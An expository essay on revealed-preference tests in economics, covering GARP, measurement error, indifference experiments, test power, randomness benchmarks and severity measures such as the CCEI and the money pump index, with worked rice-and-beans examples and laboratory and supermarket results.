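The theorem makes GARP a complete test of the record. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) concludes that once an agent's choices pass, no further test of the same data could reject them as irrational by this standard. But many different utility functions can fit the same purchases, so passing doesn't show which one, if any, the agent has in mind.

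It also follows that some claims about preferences cannot be tested with purchases like these. One is that utility is concave, which means, roughly, that a mixture of two bundles is never worth less than the corresponding mixture of their utilities. Even if a shopper dislikes mixtures, and wants either rice or beans but not both, a concave function will fit her purchases as long as they satisfy GARP.

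### How a small recording error can change the verdict

Suppose now that the agent buys (3.4,3.2) at prices (2,1) and (3.2,3.4) at prices (1,2). Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 9.8. These choices also violate GARP, for the same reason as before.

But suppose the clerk had written down the first bundle as (3.3, 3.4). It still costs 10 at the first week's prices, and the second bundle still costs 9.8, so the shopper has revealed a strict preference for the first bundle over the second. At the second week's prices, the first bundle now costs 3.3 + 6.8 = 10.1. She couldn't have afforded it with the 10 she spent, so her second purchase doesn't reveal a preference for the second bundle over the first, and there is no violation.

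Afriat's inequalities now have a solution, u₁ = 0.2, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. The proof in Dziewulski and colleagues turns such numbers into a utility function by taking the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the purchases. Here, the utility of r kilos of rice and b of beans is the smaller of 2r + b − 9.8 and 2r + 4b − 20. Utility is at most 0.2 on the first week's budget and at most 0 on the second week's. The bundles bought reach these limits, so each purchase maximised utility within its budget.

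The recorded amounts differ by 100 grams of rice and 200 grams of beans, but a smaller error could also change the result. If the first week's spending stays at exactly 10, there is a violation when the first bundle is recorded as having at least 3⅓ kilos of rice, and none when it is recorded as having less. Misreading 3.4 kilos as 3.33, with the beans adjusted to match, would therefore remove the violation. For the shopper who bought (4,2) and (2,4), the rice would have to be wrong by more than 660 grams. Both sets of choices violate GARP, and a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish them. This is one reason economists also use graded measures, such as the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), and models of measurement error.

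If the shopper bought (3.3,3.4) but the clerk wrote (3.4,3.2), the record makes a consistent pair of purchases look inconsistent. The opposite mistake would hide a violation. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so rechecking it won't reveal the mistake. The observer has to know how accurately the clerk recorded the quantities.

### Indifference

An observer can use price differences to infer a customer's strict preferences. If every slice at a pizza counter costs the same, a customer who takes onion shows at most that she finds it at least as good as pineapple. If she takes onion today and pineapple tomorrow from the same menu, and her tastes haven't changed, then she doesn't strictly prefer either. Sen objected to the weak axiom because it would count these two choices as a contradiction, even though the customer may be indifferent.

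The INET essay explains which claims about a person's preferences could be refuted by repeated choices. If the claim is that she strictly prefers onion to pineapple, one pineapple slice refutes it, even after a thousand onion slices. But a thousand pineapple slices in a row don't refute the weaker claim that she finds onion at least as good as pineapple, because she might be indifferent and take onion next time. They also don't refute the claim that she is indifferent. A single choice can't reveal indifference either, because she takes one slice whether she is indifferent or not.

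A common textbook remedy is to define the agent's "choice" from a menu as the set of all options she would be willing to take. A customer who is indifferent between onion and pineapple then chooses both, and no longer violates the weak axiom. INET objects that this makes the axiom impossible to refute. To find a violation, an observer must know that some option is not in the set, but can never be sure of having watched long enough to rule it out.

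*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) makes precise the difference between failing to observe a preference and observing that the preference is absent. To refute transitivity, an observer needs to see that x is at least as good as y, that y is at least as good as z, and that x is *not* at least as good as z. Single choices without prices show only that the chosen option is at least as good as the alternatives, so no number of them can refute transitivity. But this limit applies to only one way of collecting data. The observer could also let people pick more than one option, and penalise them for doing so carelessly.

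### Gerasimou's experiment

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) tried this at the University of St Andrews. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants that students could easily reach. Each participant saw 50 menus in random order: all 15 with two options, all 20 with three, and all 15 with four. They could choose as many options as they liked from each menu. Three of the 141 participants chose every option from every menu, and Gerasimou excluded them because their answers carried no information, which left 138.

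Each participant started with £2.40. At the end, a computer picked one of her 50 menus at random and showed her what she had chosen from it. If she had chosen only some of the options, she picked one to take home. She kept the full £2.40 if that option was among her earlier choices, and only £1.20 if it wasn't. If she had chosen everything, she kept the £2.40 but received an option at random. Choosing everything therefore risked leaving her with an option she liked less, unless she was indifferent between them.

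People chose both options in 16% of the two-option menus, and 98 of the 138 at least once chose everything on offer. Gerasimou measured each person's consistency by the smallest number of choices he would have to delete for a single ranking, with ties allowed, to fit the rest. Five people (4%) needed no deletions. The average was 10.8 deletions out of 50 choices, and the most was 28. He treated the 100 people who needed 15 or fewer as approximately consistent, a cut-off well below the lowest score among simulated random choosers. For 83 of those 100, the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie, and the 100 rankings averaged 3.3 tied pairs.

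On the exact test, 133 of 138 people were inconsistent even though they could report ties, which is evidence against the idea that indifference explains away most violations. Ties still matter, because a test that assumed strict preferences would have misdescribed most of the people who came close to consistency.

The incentives were weaker than they look, though. Choosing everything could cost a participant her favourite, but choosing the best two options out of three cost nothing, since she could still take the better one at the end. Someone who wanted to keep her options open would do exactly that. The results suggest that this, or something like it, happened. People chose exactly two options in 47% of the three-option menus. If everyone had a consistent ranking and always chose all of her best options and nothing else, that figure could not have been above 29%, given how often people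 chose both options in pairs and all three in threes. (In a consistent ranking, three options contain no tied pairs, one or three. Three times 16.2% gives an average of 0.487 tied pairs per menu, of which the 6.6% of menus with all three tied account for 0.197.)

People may have chosen second-best options for flexibility, or they may have been indifferent between the options in a pair but picked just one, which the rules allowed without penalty. Either way, the number of options someone chose is an imperfect measure of how many they considered equally good, and some of the violations may come from how people answered rather than from their preferences. People who chose more options on average tended to be less consistent, as did those who took longer to decide.

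The same customer who takes onion today and pineapple tomorrow might also be learning what she likes. To separate learning from indifference, Dohmen and Gerasimou showed people 15 menus of lotteries repeatedly, without telling them how their choices turned out (*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2025). Or she might be unable to compare the two slices, in which case her preferences are incomplete and she isn't indifferent. To tell these apart, Gerasimou combined a treatment that forces people to choose with one that doesn't, and let them select several options in both (*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, 2026).

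## What does it show when an agent passes?

Suppose a shopper spends 10 on rice and beans one week and 20 the next, at the same prices. She couldn't have afforded the second week's bundle in the first week, so her two purchases can't form a revealed-preference cycle, whatever she buys. They would satisfy GARP even if she chose them at random.

An experiment with two budgets that never cross also has no chance of finding a violation. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) give this example in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. They report a worry among economists that tests on annual spending are weak, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable, so each year's budget tends to contain the previous year's.

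Even when an agent could fail, the test may not test transitivity. With only two goods, every longer circle of purchases includes two that contradict each other directly, so the weak axiom would already have caught it. With more goods, it depends on the prices. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock give the exact condition in *Transitivity of preferences*. Among any three sets of prices, each divided by the amount spent, some weighted average of two must be at least as high as the third for every good, or at least as low for every good. If every three sets meet this condition, a longer circle can't occur without a direct contradiction. Prices of (1,2,3), (3,2,1) and (2,2,2), with the same spending each week, meet it because the last set is the average of the other two. The prices in the example with rice, beans and lentils don't, so those three purchases could form a circle although no two of them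 contradicted each other.

### Comparing the agent with a random chooser

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an agent who does not satisfy the axiom. To calculate it, an observer has to specify how such an agent would choose. The simplest assumption is that she picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line.

The two crossing budgets for rice and beans have prices (2,1) and (1,2), with 10 to spend each time. The lines cross where the shopper buys 3⅓ kilos of each. In the first week she can buy from 0 to 5 kilos of rice, and her bundle would have been cheaper in the second week only if it has more than 3⅓ kilos of rice, which is true on a third of the line. Likewise, her second bundle would have been cheaper in the first week only if it has more than 3⅓ kilos of beans, which is also true on a third of its line. She violates GARP only if both bundles fall in these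 thirds, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. So the random shopper passes 8 times in 9, or about 89% of the time.

If she faces ten such pairs of budgets, each with different goods, only purchases within a pair can contradict each other. She passes all ten with probability (8/9)¹⁰, so about 31% of random shoppers would still look perfectly consistent after twenty purchases. It would take 26 pairs to bring that figure below 5%.

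Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced this way of measuring power, which simulates many random choosers on the budgets that people actually faced and counts how many violate the axiom. The result depends on what "random" means, and Bronars tried three versions. The first picks uniformly from the budget line, the second draws random spending shares that are equal across goods on average, and the third draws shares centred on what people actually spent.

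The choice of version matters even for rice and beans. If the shopper picks the proportion of rice in her basket uniformly at random, instead of a point on the budget line, the probability of a violation rises from 1/9 to 1/4. If she spends a random share of her budget between a third and two thirds on rice, the probability is zero.

An observer can also build the random chooser from real choices. For each budget, the observer picks one of the participants' choices at random, and combines the picks across budgets into an imaginary participant. In an example with two budgets, Andreoni and colleagues show that this method can give a power of 25% or 0%, depending on where people's choices fell, while the uniform chooser gives about 12% in both cases. But the method can make the test look more demanding than it is, because an imaginary participant who combines someone who loves rice with someone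 who loves beans may be less consistent than any real person, even one who makes mistakes. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also propose a version that mostly combines people who chose alike on the other budgets.

Power also changes once the agent has started choosing. In an example adapted from Boccardi (2017), *What Can Be Learned from Behavior?*, a customer chooses a pizza topping from onion, pineapple and mushroom, and then from onion and mushroom. A random chooser contradicts herself a third of the time, because she takes onion or mushroom from the first menu two times in three, and then switches half the time. But if she starts with pineapple, her second choice can't contradict her first, so passing tells us nothing about whether she is consistent. A customer who starts with onion and passes has passed a test that a random chooser would fail half the time.

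### Subtracting the passes that chance explains

In 2011 the economists Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford, building on an idea of Reinhard Selten's, combined the pass rate and the power in a single score. The score is the share of people who pass minus the share of random choosers who would pass, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If everybody passes on the two budgets for rice and beans, the score is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. On budgets that never cross, the score is 0 because random choosers always pass too.

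Andreoni and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate the score for two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner at varying rates of exchange. In the other, they chose gambles by trading off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The table gives the percentage of people who satisfied GARP, with the score in brackets.

| | Sharing money | Choosing gambles |
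|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 91% | 56% |
| Random: uniform on the budget line | 25% (0.66) | 9% (0.47) |
| Random: shares equal on average | 41% (0.50) | 20% (0.36) |
| Random: shares centred on real spending | 56% (0.35) | 14% (0.42) |

With either of the first two random choosers, consistency explains people's sharing better than it explains their gambling, but with the last one the order reverses. So anyone using the score still has to decide what random behaviour looks like. The score also shows why a pass rate, for people or for language models, is hard to interpret without knowing how a random chooser would do on the same menus.

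### How much data could refute a theory?

The experimenter usually picks the menus, and may want a particular result. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) imagine a theorist, Alice, who wants to convince a sceptical journal editor of her theory. She can choose the questions but can't tamper with the answers. Suppose her theory is that people's preferences are complete and transitive, and she asks someone to choose between pizza toppings: onion or pineapple, then mushroom or olives, then ham or peppers. If she never repeats a topping, some ranking will fit the answers however many questions she asks.

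Bob wants to know how long a questionnaire has to be before Alice can't play this trick. He can work this out from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from machine learning. It is the largest number of questions someone could put in a questionnaire and still have the theory fit every possible pattern of answers. In any longer questionnaire, at least one pattern of answers would refute the theory. For completeness and transitivity alone, the VC dimension is infinite when there are infinitely many options.

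Basu and Echenique work out what passing shows for three theories about bets, where each bet pays an amount that depends on which of several states of the world occurs. They assume throughout that people take the payoffs at face value.

- Under expected utility, the agent gives each state a probability and prefers the bet with the higher average payoff. With ten states, 11 questions are enough for Bob.
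- Under Choquet expected utility, the agent's weights for events needn't add up as probabilities do. Bob now needs more than 250 questions for ten states, and more than 180,000 for twenty.
- Under max–min expected utility, the agent has several sets of probabilities in mind and judges each bet by the one that makes it look worst. With three or more states, no number of questions is enough.

Economists designed the last two theories to accommodate people who dislike unknown odds, whose choices can contradict expected utility. Because these theories allow more patterns of choice, a pass shows less about the agent.

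If a theory's VC dimension is infinite, the length of a questionnaire never guarantees that it could have refuted the theory. Even a short questionnaire can still refute such a theory, as three questions about three toppings can refute transitivity. If Bob can read the questions, he can check directly whether any answers would have refuted Alice, so he hardly needs the VC dimension. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) notes a practical limit, which is that the VC dimension is known for very few economic models.

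### Making randomness the default

Power describes a set of budgets, and Beatty and Crawford's score describes a group of people, so neither shows whether a particular shopper is consistent or merely lucky. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues propose a test for a single person in *Are consumers rational?* (2021), published in final form as *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (2025). Their null hypothesis is that the shopper chooses at random, and they reject it only if her purchases are much more consistent than chance would explain. In earlier statistical tests, the null hypothesis was that the shopper is consistent.

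The random shopper in this test picks a mix of goods, such as two parts rice to one part beans, without looking at the prices or at how much she has to spend. Then she buys as much of that mix as she can afford. If that is how she shops, it is an accident which mix went with which budget, and any other pairing was equally likely. The test uses this as follows:

1. Calculate the CCEI of her real purchases. This is the largest fraction of each budget that can be kept in the comparisons without a violation, so it is 1 if she satisfies GARP.
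2. Keep the budgets as they are, shuffle her mixes among them, and scale each mix up or down to use up its new budget.
3. Calculate the CCEI of the shuffled purchases, and repeat for every possible order, or for a large random sample if there are too many.
4. Find the fraction of orders that score at least as high as the real one. If it is 5% or less, reject randomness at the 5% level.

Cherchye and colleagues illustrate this with nine invented purchases of two goods that violate GARP slightly, with a CCEI of 0.984. There are 362,880 ways to order nine mixes, and 2.49% of them score 0.984 or more. So the test rejects randomness at the 5% level, but not at the 1% level, even though the shopper fails GARP. If the budgets never cross, the shopper is certain to pass GARP, but the test doesn't reject randomness, because every order scores 1 and the fraction is 100%. The test also can't reject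 randomness with fewer than four purchases. Three mixes have only six orders, and the real one always counts, so the fraction can't be lower than one in six.

Rejection shows that the shopper's mixes suit her budgets better than chance would explain. It doesn't show that she has a utility function in mind, or even that she wasn't choosing at random in some other way. Suppose she faces the prices (2,1) and (1,2) five times each, and each time spends a random share of her budget, between a third and two thirds, on rice. She always buys more kilos of whichever food is cheaper, and never violates GARP. A shuffled record passes only if all five mixes with more beans fall in the weeks when beans are cheap, which has a probability of 1 in 252. The test therefore rejects randomness at the 1% level, even though she chose her spending shares at random.

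This isn't a mistake by the test's own definition, because she is also an approximate utility maximiser. If her utility were √(rice × beans), she would do best to spend exactly half on each, and her random shares always get her at least 94% of the best possible utility. Cherchye and colleagues prove that nobody can be both random and an approximate maximiser if prices and incomes vary enough, but their proof is about shoppers who pick mixes of goods at random, not spending shares. They acknowledge that this is only one of many ways to model random behaviour.

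The test can also miss a consistent shopper. Someone who always wants two slices of bread with each egg buys the same mix at any price, so shuffling changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such people by assuming that more of any single good is always better. They also describe a household in which Ann buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob buys the reverse, and one of them is picked at random each week to go shopping. The household counts as random, although Ann and Bob each have definite tastes.

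On laboratory data, the test usually rejects randomness. Cherchye and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which people made 50 choices about how much to keep and how much to give away. At the 1% level, it rejected randomness for 72% of the 76 people who had one possible recipient, and for 83% of the 65 who had two.

The results for supermarket shoppers are much weaker. The data covered the food purchases of 494 households over two years, grouped into four-week periods. Most households violated GARP, but their median CCEI was 0.97, which economists would usually take as a sign of nearly consistent behaviour. Yet the test rejected randomness for only 30% of households at the 5% level, and for 10% at the 1% level. If all the households had been choosing at random, it would have rejected no more than about 5% and 1%, so some were clearly not choosing at random. For the rest, a high CCEI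 was no evidence of consistency, because their shuffled purchases scored about as well.

This doesn't show that those households chose at random either. In simulations with two goods and shoppers who satisfied GARP after a 5% allowance, the test rejected randomness at the 5% level in 44% of cases after ten purchases and in nearly all cases after twenty. But the simulated prices varied by a factor of up to ten, and supermarket prices rarely vary that much. So a household may be quite consistent but never face prices that would show it.

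Cherchye and colleagues also tested a narrower theory, in which an extra unit of money is always worth the same to the household. The households fitted it less well, with a median CCEI of 0.84, but the rate at which random purchasing was rejected at the 1% level rose from 10% to 24%. Random purchases fit the narrower theory badly, so even an imperfect fit to real purchases is informative.

### What a pass leaves open

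Even after a shopper passes a demanding test, an observer may not be able to predict what she will buy next. Many utility functions fit her past purchases, and they can imply different choices under budgets she hasn't faced.

Suppose a shopper buys 2.5 kilos of rice and 5 of beans when rice costs 2 and beans cost 1 per kilo. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans. She spends 10 each time. In the third week both goods will cost 1, and she will spend 7.5, exactly enough for either of her earlier bundles. If she bought less than 2.5 kilos of rice, she would violate GARP, because the new bundle would have cost less in the first week than the one she chose then. If she bought more than 5 kilos, she would violate it for the same reason, this time because of her choice in the second week. Any amount from 2.5 to 5 kilos is consistent with both choices.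 Her record therefore rules out two thirds of the new budget line, but only if she stays consistent.

Boccardi counts the rankings that fit an agent's choices. Five options can be strictly ranked in 120 ways. If an agent picks a from {a, b, c} and d from {a, c, d, e}, eight of those rankings still fit. Two of the eight rank b highest among b, c and e, two rank c highest, and four rank e highest. Observing the agent's choices from all 20 menus of two or three options is enough to guarantee that at most one ranking fits. Even if one does, the agent could still depart from it on one of the six larger menus.

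The same difficulty affects claims about what sort of preferences an agent has. An economist might want to know whether a shopper whose income doubled would buy twice as much of everything. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, warn against finding one utility function that fits the shopper's choices and checking whether it has this property, because another function that fits equally well may not have it. They instead bound how far any fitting function is likely to be from the true one. If the fitted function is further than that from every function with the property, they conclude that the shopper's preferences lack it, with a small and calculable chance of error. They say that such tests can never prove a record consistent or inconsistent with a theory.

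### When more data recover the preference

Under some conditions, all the preferences that fit a growing record do close in on the true one. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions for choices between two options at a time:

- The agent has one complete preference and always chooses in accordance with it.
- The preference is continuous, so that if the agent clearly prefers x to y, small enough changes to x and y don't reverse this.
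- The preference is locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the first is strictly better.
- The experiment keeps growing, so that its questions eventually come close to every possible comparison.

Local strictness matters most because it excludes an agent who is indifferent between everything. That agent's preference would fit any choices. Continuity lets the observer draw conclusions about options she has never offered from similar options she has offered.

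In a second version of the result, the agent can make mistakes. The experimenter draws the pairs at random, and whenever the agent strictly prefers one option, he must choose it more than half the time. The experimenter then picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest of his choices. As the number of choices grows, this estimate approaches his true preference, even if she doesn't know how often he errs.

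Both versions allow the number of questions needed to vary from agent to agent. Basu and Echenique study a stronger requirement, that an observer can name in advance a sample size large enough to predict most new choices with high probability, whichever preference in the theory the agent has and however the questions are drawn. An observer can do this exactly when the theory's VC dimension is finite. The dimension is finite for expected utility, but infinite for max–min expected utility with three or more states and for a theory that assumes only completeness and transitivity over infinitely many options.

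Gauthier and colleagues cite a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra (2006), who showed that a manageable number of observations is enough to predict a shopper's purchases if there is a known limit on how sharply those purchases can change with her income. The guarantee holds on average over the kinds of prices that tend to come up, so predictions may still be badly wrong at prices that rarely occur.

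All these results assume that the agent has a preference to recover. Chambers and colleagues don't require it to be transitive, so their method could in principle recover a circular one. But the preference has to stay the same throughout the experiment, and the more questions the experimenter asks to identify it, the more time it has to change.

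## How large must a violation be before it counts against a person?

The shopper who bought (4,2) and then (2,4) fails GARP, and so does the shopper who bought (3.4,3.2) and then (3.2,3.4). The bundles the first shopper passed over were cheaper than the ones she bought by 2 out of 10, while the second shopper's were cheaper by only 0.2. Most people who make enough choices fail GARP at least once, so economists have looked for ways to measure how badly they fail.

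### Three measures of severity

Afriat proposed the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) in the early 1970s to measure how far the comparisons must be weakened before the violations disappear. The observer compares a purchase only with bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, rather than with every bundle that cost the same or less. If she bought x at prices p, then x counts as revealed preferred to y only when p·y ≤ e × (p·x). The CCEI is the largest e between 0 and 1 that leaves no violation.

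In the record with (4,2) and (2,4), the shopper spent 10 each time and the rejected bundle cost 8. If e is 0.9, the reduced budget is 9, which is still more than 8, so the violation remains. If e is 0.8, the rejected bundles cost exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither choice reveals a strict preference and GARP is satisfied. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. In the other record, the rejected bundles cost 9.8, so the CCEI is 0.98.

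The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who buys each bundle in the week when it is cheap and sells it to the shopper in the week when she pays more for it. The trader buys (4,2) for 8 at the second week's prices and sells it for 10 at the first week's, then does the reverse with (2,4). He makes 4 in total, and the shopper spends 20, so the index is 4/20 = 20%. For the small violation it is 0.4/20 = 2%. In general, for a circle of n purchases, the index is

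Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the purchase after the last one is the first. The trader is imaginary, and the index doesn't depend on whether anyone could really trade this way.

Houtman and Maks suggested in 1985 that observers count the choices they would have to drop to make the rest consistent. Gerasimou applied this measure to the gift-card choices. It doesn't require prices, but it gives our two shoppers the same score, because in each record dropping either purchase removes the violation.

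The table adds two more records. One is the three-week example with rice, beans and lentils. In the other, the shopper buys 5 kilos of rice and no beans in the first week instead of (4,2).

| Purchases | CCEI | Money pump index | Choices to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2), then (2,4) | 0.80 | 20% | 1 of 2 |
| (3.4,3.2), then (3.2,3.4) | 0.98 | 2% | 1 of 2 |
| (5,0), then (2,4) | 0.80 | 35% | 1 of 2 |
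| Three weeks of rice, beans and lentils | 0.90 | 10% | 1 of 3 |

The shopper who bought only rice has the same CCEI as the one who bought (4,2), but a much higher money pump index. In the second week, her earlier bundle would have cost 5 instead of 8. This raises the money pump index, which adds up all the steps in the circle. It doesn't affect the CCEI, because a circle disappears as soon as one of its steps does, and the first to disappear is the step in which the rejected bundle cost 8.

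Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, show that the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks measure belong to one family. Each measure in the family assigns every purchase a fraction from 0 to 1 and multiplies that purchase's budget by it in the comparisons. The CCEI requires all the fractions to be equal. The Houtman–Maks measure allows only 1, which keeps a purchase, and 0, which drops it. An index that Varian proposed in 1990 allows any fractions, so an observer can shrink one budget and leave the rest alone.

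The CCEI is also by far the easiest to compute. An observer can find it by trying different values of e and checking GARP each time. Computing the money pump index requires a search through the circles, and 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ circles.

### When the measures disagree

A shopper can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose she buys (3,1) at prices (3,1), and then (2,4) at prices (1,2), spending 10 each time. In the first week (2,4) would also have cost 10, so her choice reveals that she finds (3,1) at least as good. In the second week (3,1) would have cost only 5, so her choice reveals that she strictly prefers (2,4), which violates GARP. But any reduction in the first budget, however small, makes (2,4) unaffordable that week and removes the violation, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 5/20 = 25%.

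Now suppose she bought 20 grams more rice and 10 grams less beans in the second week. She still spends 10, but the new bundle would have cost 10.05 at the first week's prices, so she couldn't have afforded it then. There is no violation, and the money pump index falls from 25% to zero. Andrews describes how the CCEI can miss a violation and how money pump indices can jump after a tiny change in what someone buys. He shows that the CCEI has probability zero of missing a violation if an experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then almost never happen.

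In ordinary data the measures mostly agree. Echenique, Lee and Shum compared the money pump index with how far the CCEI falls below 1, and found a correlation of 0.78 for circles of two purchases. The correlation fell to 0.52 when they included circles of up to four.

In *Consumer Theory with Misperceived Tastes*, de Clippel and Rozen (2018) measure severity by how badly a shopper must have misjudged her own trade-offs, and this measure rates our two shoppers equally. When rice costs twice as much as beans, a shopper who chooses well buys rice until one more kilo is worth exactly two kilos of beans to her. Both of our shoppers moved from one bundle to the other by swapping rice for beans, kilo for kilo. One stable utility function can explain either record only if, on one of the two occasions, the more expensive food was worth no more to the shopper than the same weight of the cheaper one,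 though she bought as if it were worth twice as much. Each shopper therefore misjudged by a factor of two, which gives a de Clippel–Rozen index of 0.5. The smaller violation involves less money because that shopper made the same misjudgement over 200 grams instead of 2 kilos.

### Choosing a pass mark

An observer has to decide how low a score must be before the behaviour counts as inconsistent. With a pass mark of 0.95, the shopper with the small violation passes and the one with the large violation fails. With 0.99, both fail. Varian suggested 0.95 in 1993 for what he called "sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to 5%. He acknowledged that it had no real basis, as Echenique (2021) recounts in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

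Small differences in the pass mark can have a large effect on how many people pass. In *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021), the most general test's pass marks at the 10%, 5% and 1% significance levels all lie between 0.99 and 1. Yet 51 of the 65 participants pass at the 10% level, 44 at the 5% level and 41 at the 1% level.

An observer could try to base the threshold on how small a difference people can notice. Paweł Dziewulski has shown that a shopper who can't tell similar bundles apart can have a CCEI below 1. If experiments showed that most people don't notice differences of 2%, a score of 0.98 would not be a sign of unstable preferences. But the observer would have to get the threshold from those experiments, since the shopping record doesn't contain it.

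Another option is to compare the person with a random chooser, as in the shuffling test of Cherchye and colleagues. This replaces the pass mark on the CCEI with a significance level, which is also a convention. It also measures whether the person does better than chance rather than how large their mistakes are. A shopper can do far better than chance and still make large mistakes, or make only tiny mistakes on budgets where a random chooser would do just as well.

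### What a score of 0.8 means

Many papers describe a person with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of her income. Echenique objects that wasting money means paying more than necessary for something, and nobody has said what that something is. It can't be utility, since no utility function fits her choices. If it is the bundles themselves, the waste isn't 20%. His example, rescaled, is the shopper who bought (5,0) and then (2,4), paying 20 in total. If she had bought both bundles at the first week's prices, she would have paid 18, which is 10% less. If she had bought each bundle in the other week, she would have paid 13, which is 35% less.

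*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a more careful reading of the CCEI. A score of 0.8 means that, by some utility function, a consumer could never have done better while spending less than 80% of what she spent. By any utility function, at least one of her purchases fails every standard above 80%. Echenique recommends this wording, which is very different from saying "she wastes a fifth of her income".

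Some waste doesn't affect the score either. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, adapt an example from Polisson and Quah. A shopper buys (2,2) at prices (2,2) around Thanksgiving and (1,1) at prices (1,1) in December. She spends 10 in total, but could have bought the same two bundles for 8 by buying the larger one in December, when prices were lower. Her CCEI is still 1, because she may have wanted the larger meal at Thanksgiving.

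Echenique also objects to ranking people by their scores. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. With one, they spend 10% of their money on the first of two goods and 90% on the second, and with the other they do the reverse. Alice acts on the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice seems much more consistent, yet at the prices in the example both have a CCEI of exactly 0.8. The Houtman–Maks measure separates them, since an observer has to drop one of Alice's ten choices and five of Bob's to make the rest consistent.

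In another of Echenique's examples the order reverses. Two shoppers each switch between two sets of tastes, and the one whose tastes are further apart has the higher CCEI, nearly 0.50 against about 0.42. Echenique concedes that his measure of the distance between tastes is arbitrary. One could also reply that the CCEI was meant to measure only how much money the resulting contradictions involve, not how often or how far someone's tastes change. That seems a fair defence of the index, but it doesn't justify calling one person more rational than another because her CCEI is higher.

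Even when the ranking is right, the distances between CCEI scores may mean little. In Echenique's example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 corresponds to a different change in underlying tastes than a rise from 0.80 to 0.85. A regression that relates the CCEI to income treats the two rises as equal.

The score also depends on the budgets. Echenique describes a person with two fixed sets of tastes who scores about 0.2 on one pair of budgets and has no violation on another. The second pair differs from the first only in which goods are cheap, so simulated random choosers would do equally well on both, and comparing the budgets' power wouldn't reveal the difference. Echenique recommends reporting several measures and saying what each one leaves out.

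### Scores in the laboratory

In 2007 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and co-authors published an experiment whose design many others have adopted. Participants divide money between two accounts, and chance decides which one pays out. The exchange rate between the accounts changes each round, which gives the participant a new budget line. According to *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the average CCEI was 0.937.

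In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues took the task out of the university laboratory and gave it to more than a thousand members of Dutch households, whose average score was lower, at 0.881. They wanted to measure the quality of people's decisions without mistaking unusual preferences, beliefs or circumstances for bad choices. People with higher scores tended to be wealthier, and the researchers suggested that the ability to make sound decisions might partly explain differences in wealth.

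However, a participant can score highly in this task and still make some very poor choices. Suppose the two accounts are equally likely to pay, and a participant always puts everything into the left one. Her choices satisfy GARP because they fit a utility function that counts only money in the left account. But whenever the right account offers a better rate, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing that account instead. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) reanalysed three experiments of this kind, including the Dutch one, in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*. Many people with scores close to 1 were far from maximising expected utility, and the CCEI gave little indication of which ones.

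The scores also tend to fall as the task gets longer or more complicated. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report in *GARP-EFM* that in an experiment with three accounts and 50 budgets, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. These people had more chances to contradict themselves than those in the 2007 experiment, so the results don't show that they were less consistent.

### Scores in the supermarket

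Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to American supermarket data similar to the data Cherchye and colleagues later used. They grouped purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly because people stock up. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP, and all but one of these had a pair of purchases that directly contradicted each other.

Most of the violations were small. The money pump index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213, and few households had a typical violation above 10%. Violations were also infrequent. The median household had two violating pairs of periods out of a possible 325, so the $12.80 is the size of a typical contradiction, not a monthly loss. Older, poorer and less educated households had larger violations.

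Echenique, Lee and Shum also looked for seasonal changes in taste, such as wanting more ice cream in summer, which might make violations larger between summer and winter than between two cooler seasons. The average index was smaller between summer and winter, at 1.52%, than between winter and spring, at 2.16%. They suggest that shops may lower the price of ice cream when demand is high, which would keep the test from detecting a seasonal change in tastes.

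Crawford and Pless found much lower consistency in Danish data. They studied 1,664 households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases in 2015, and they treated each shopping day as a separate choice. The average CCEI was 0.51, compared with 0.97 in the American data and 0.99 in another study that grouped purchases by month. Crawford and Pless conclude that households waste almost half their day-to-day budgets. They attribute the lower score mainly to the larger number of choices, since their households shopped on an average of about 129 days and the earlier studies had only 24 or 26 observations per household. They also kept every product separate, while the earlier studies combined similar ones.

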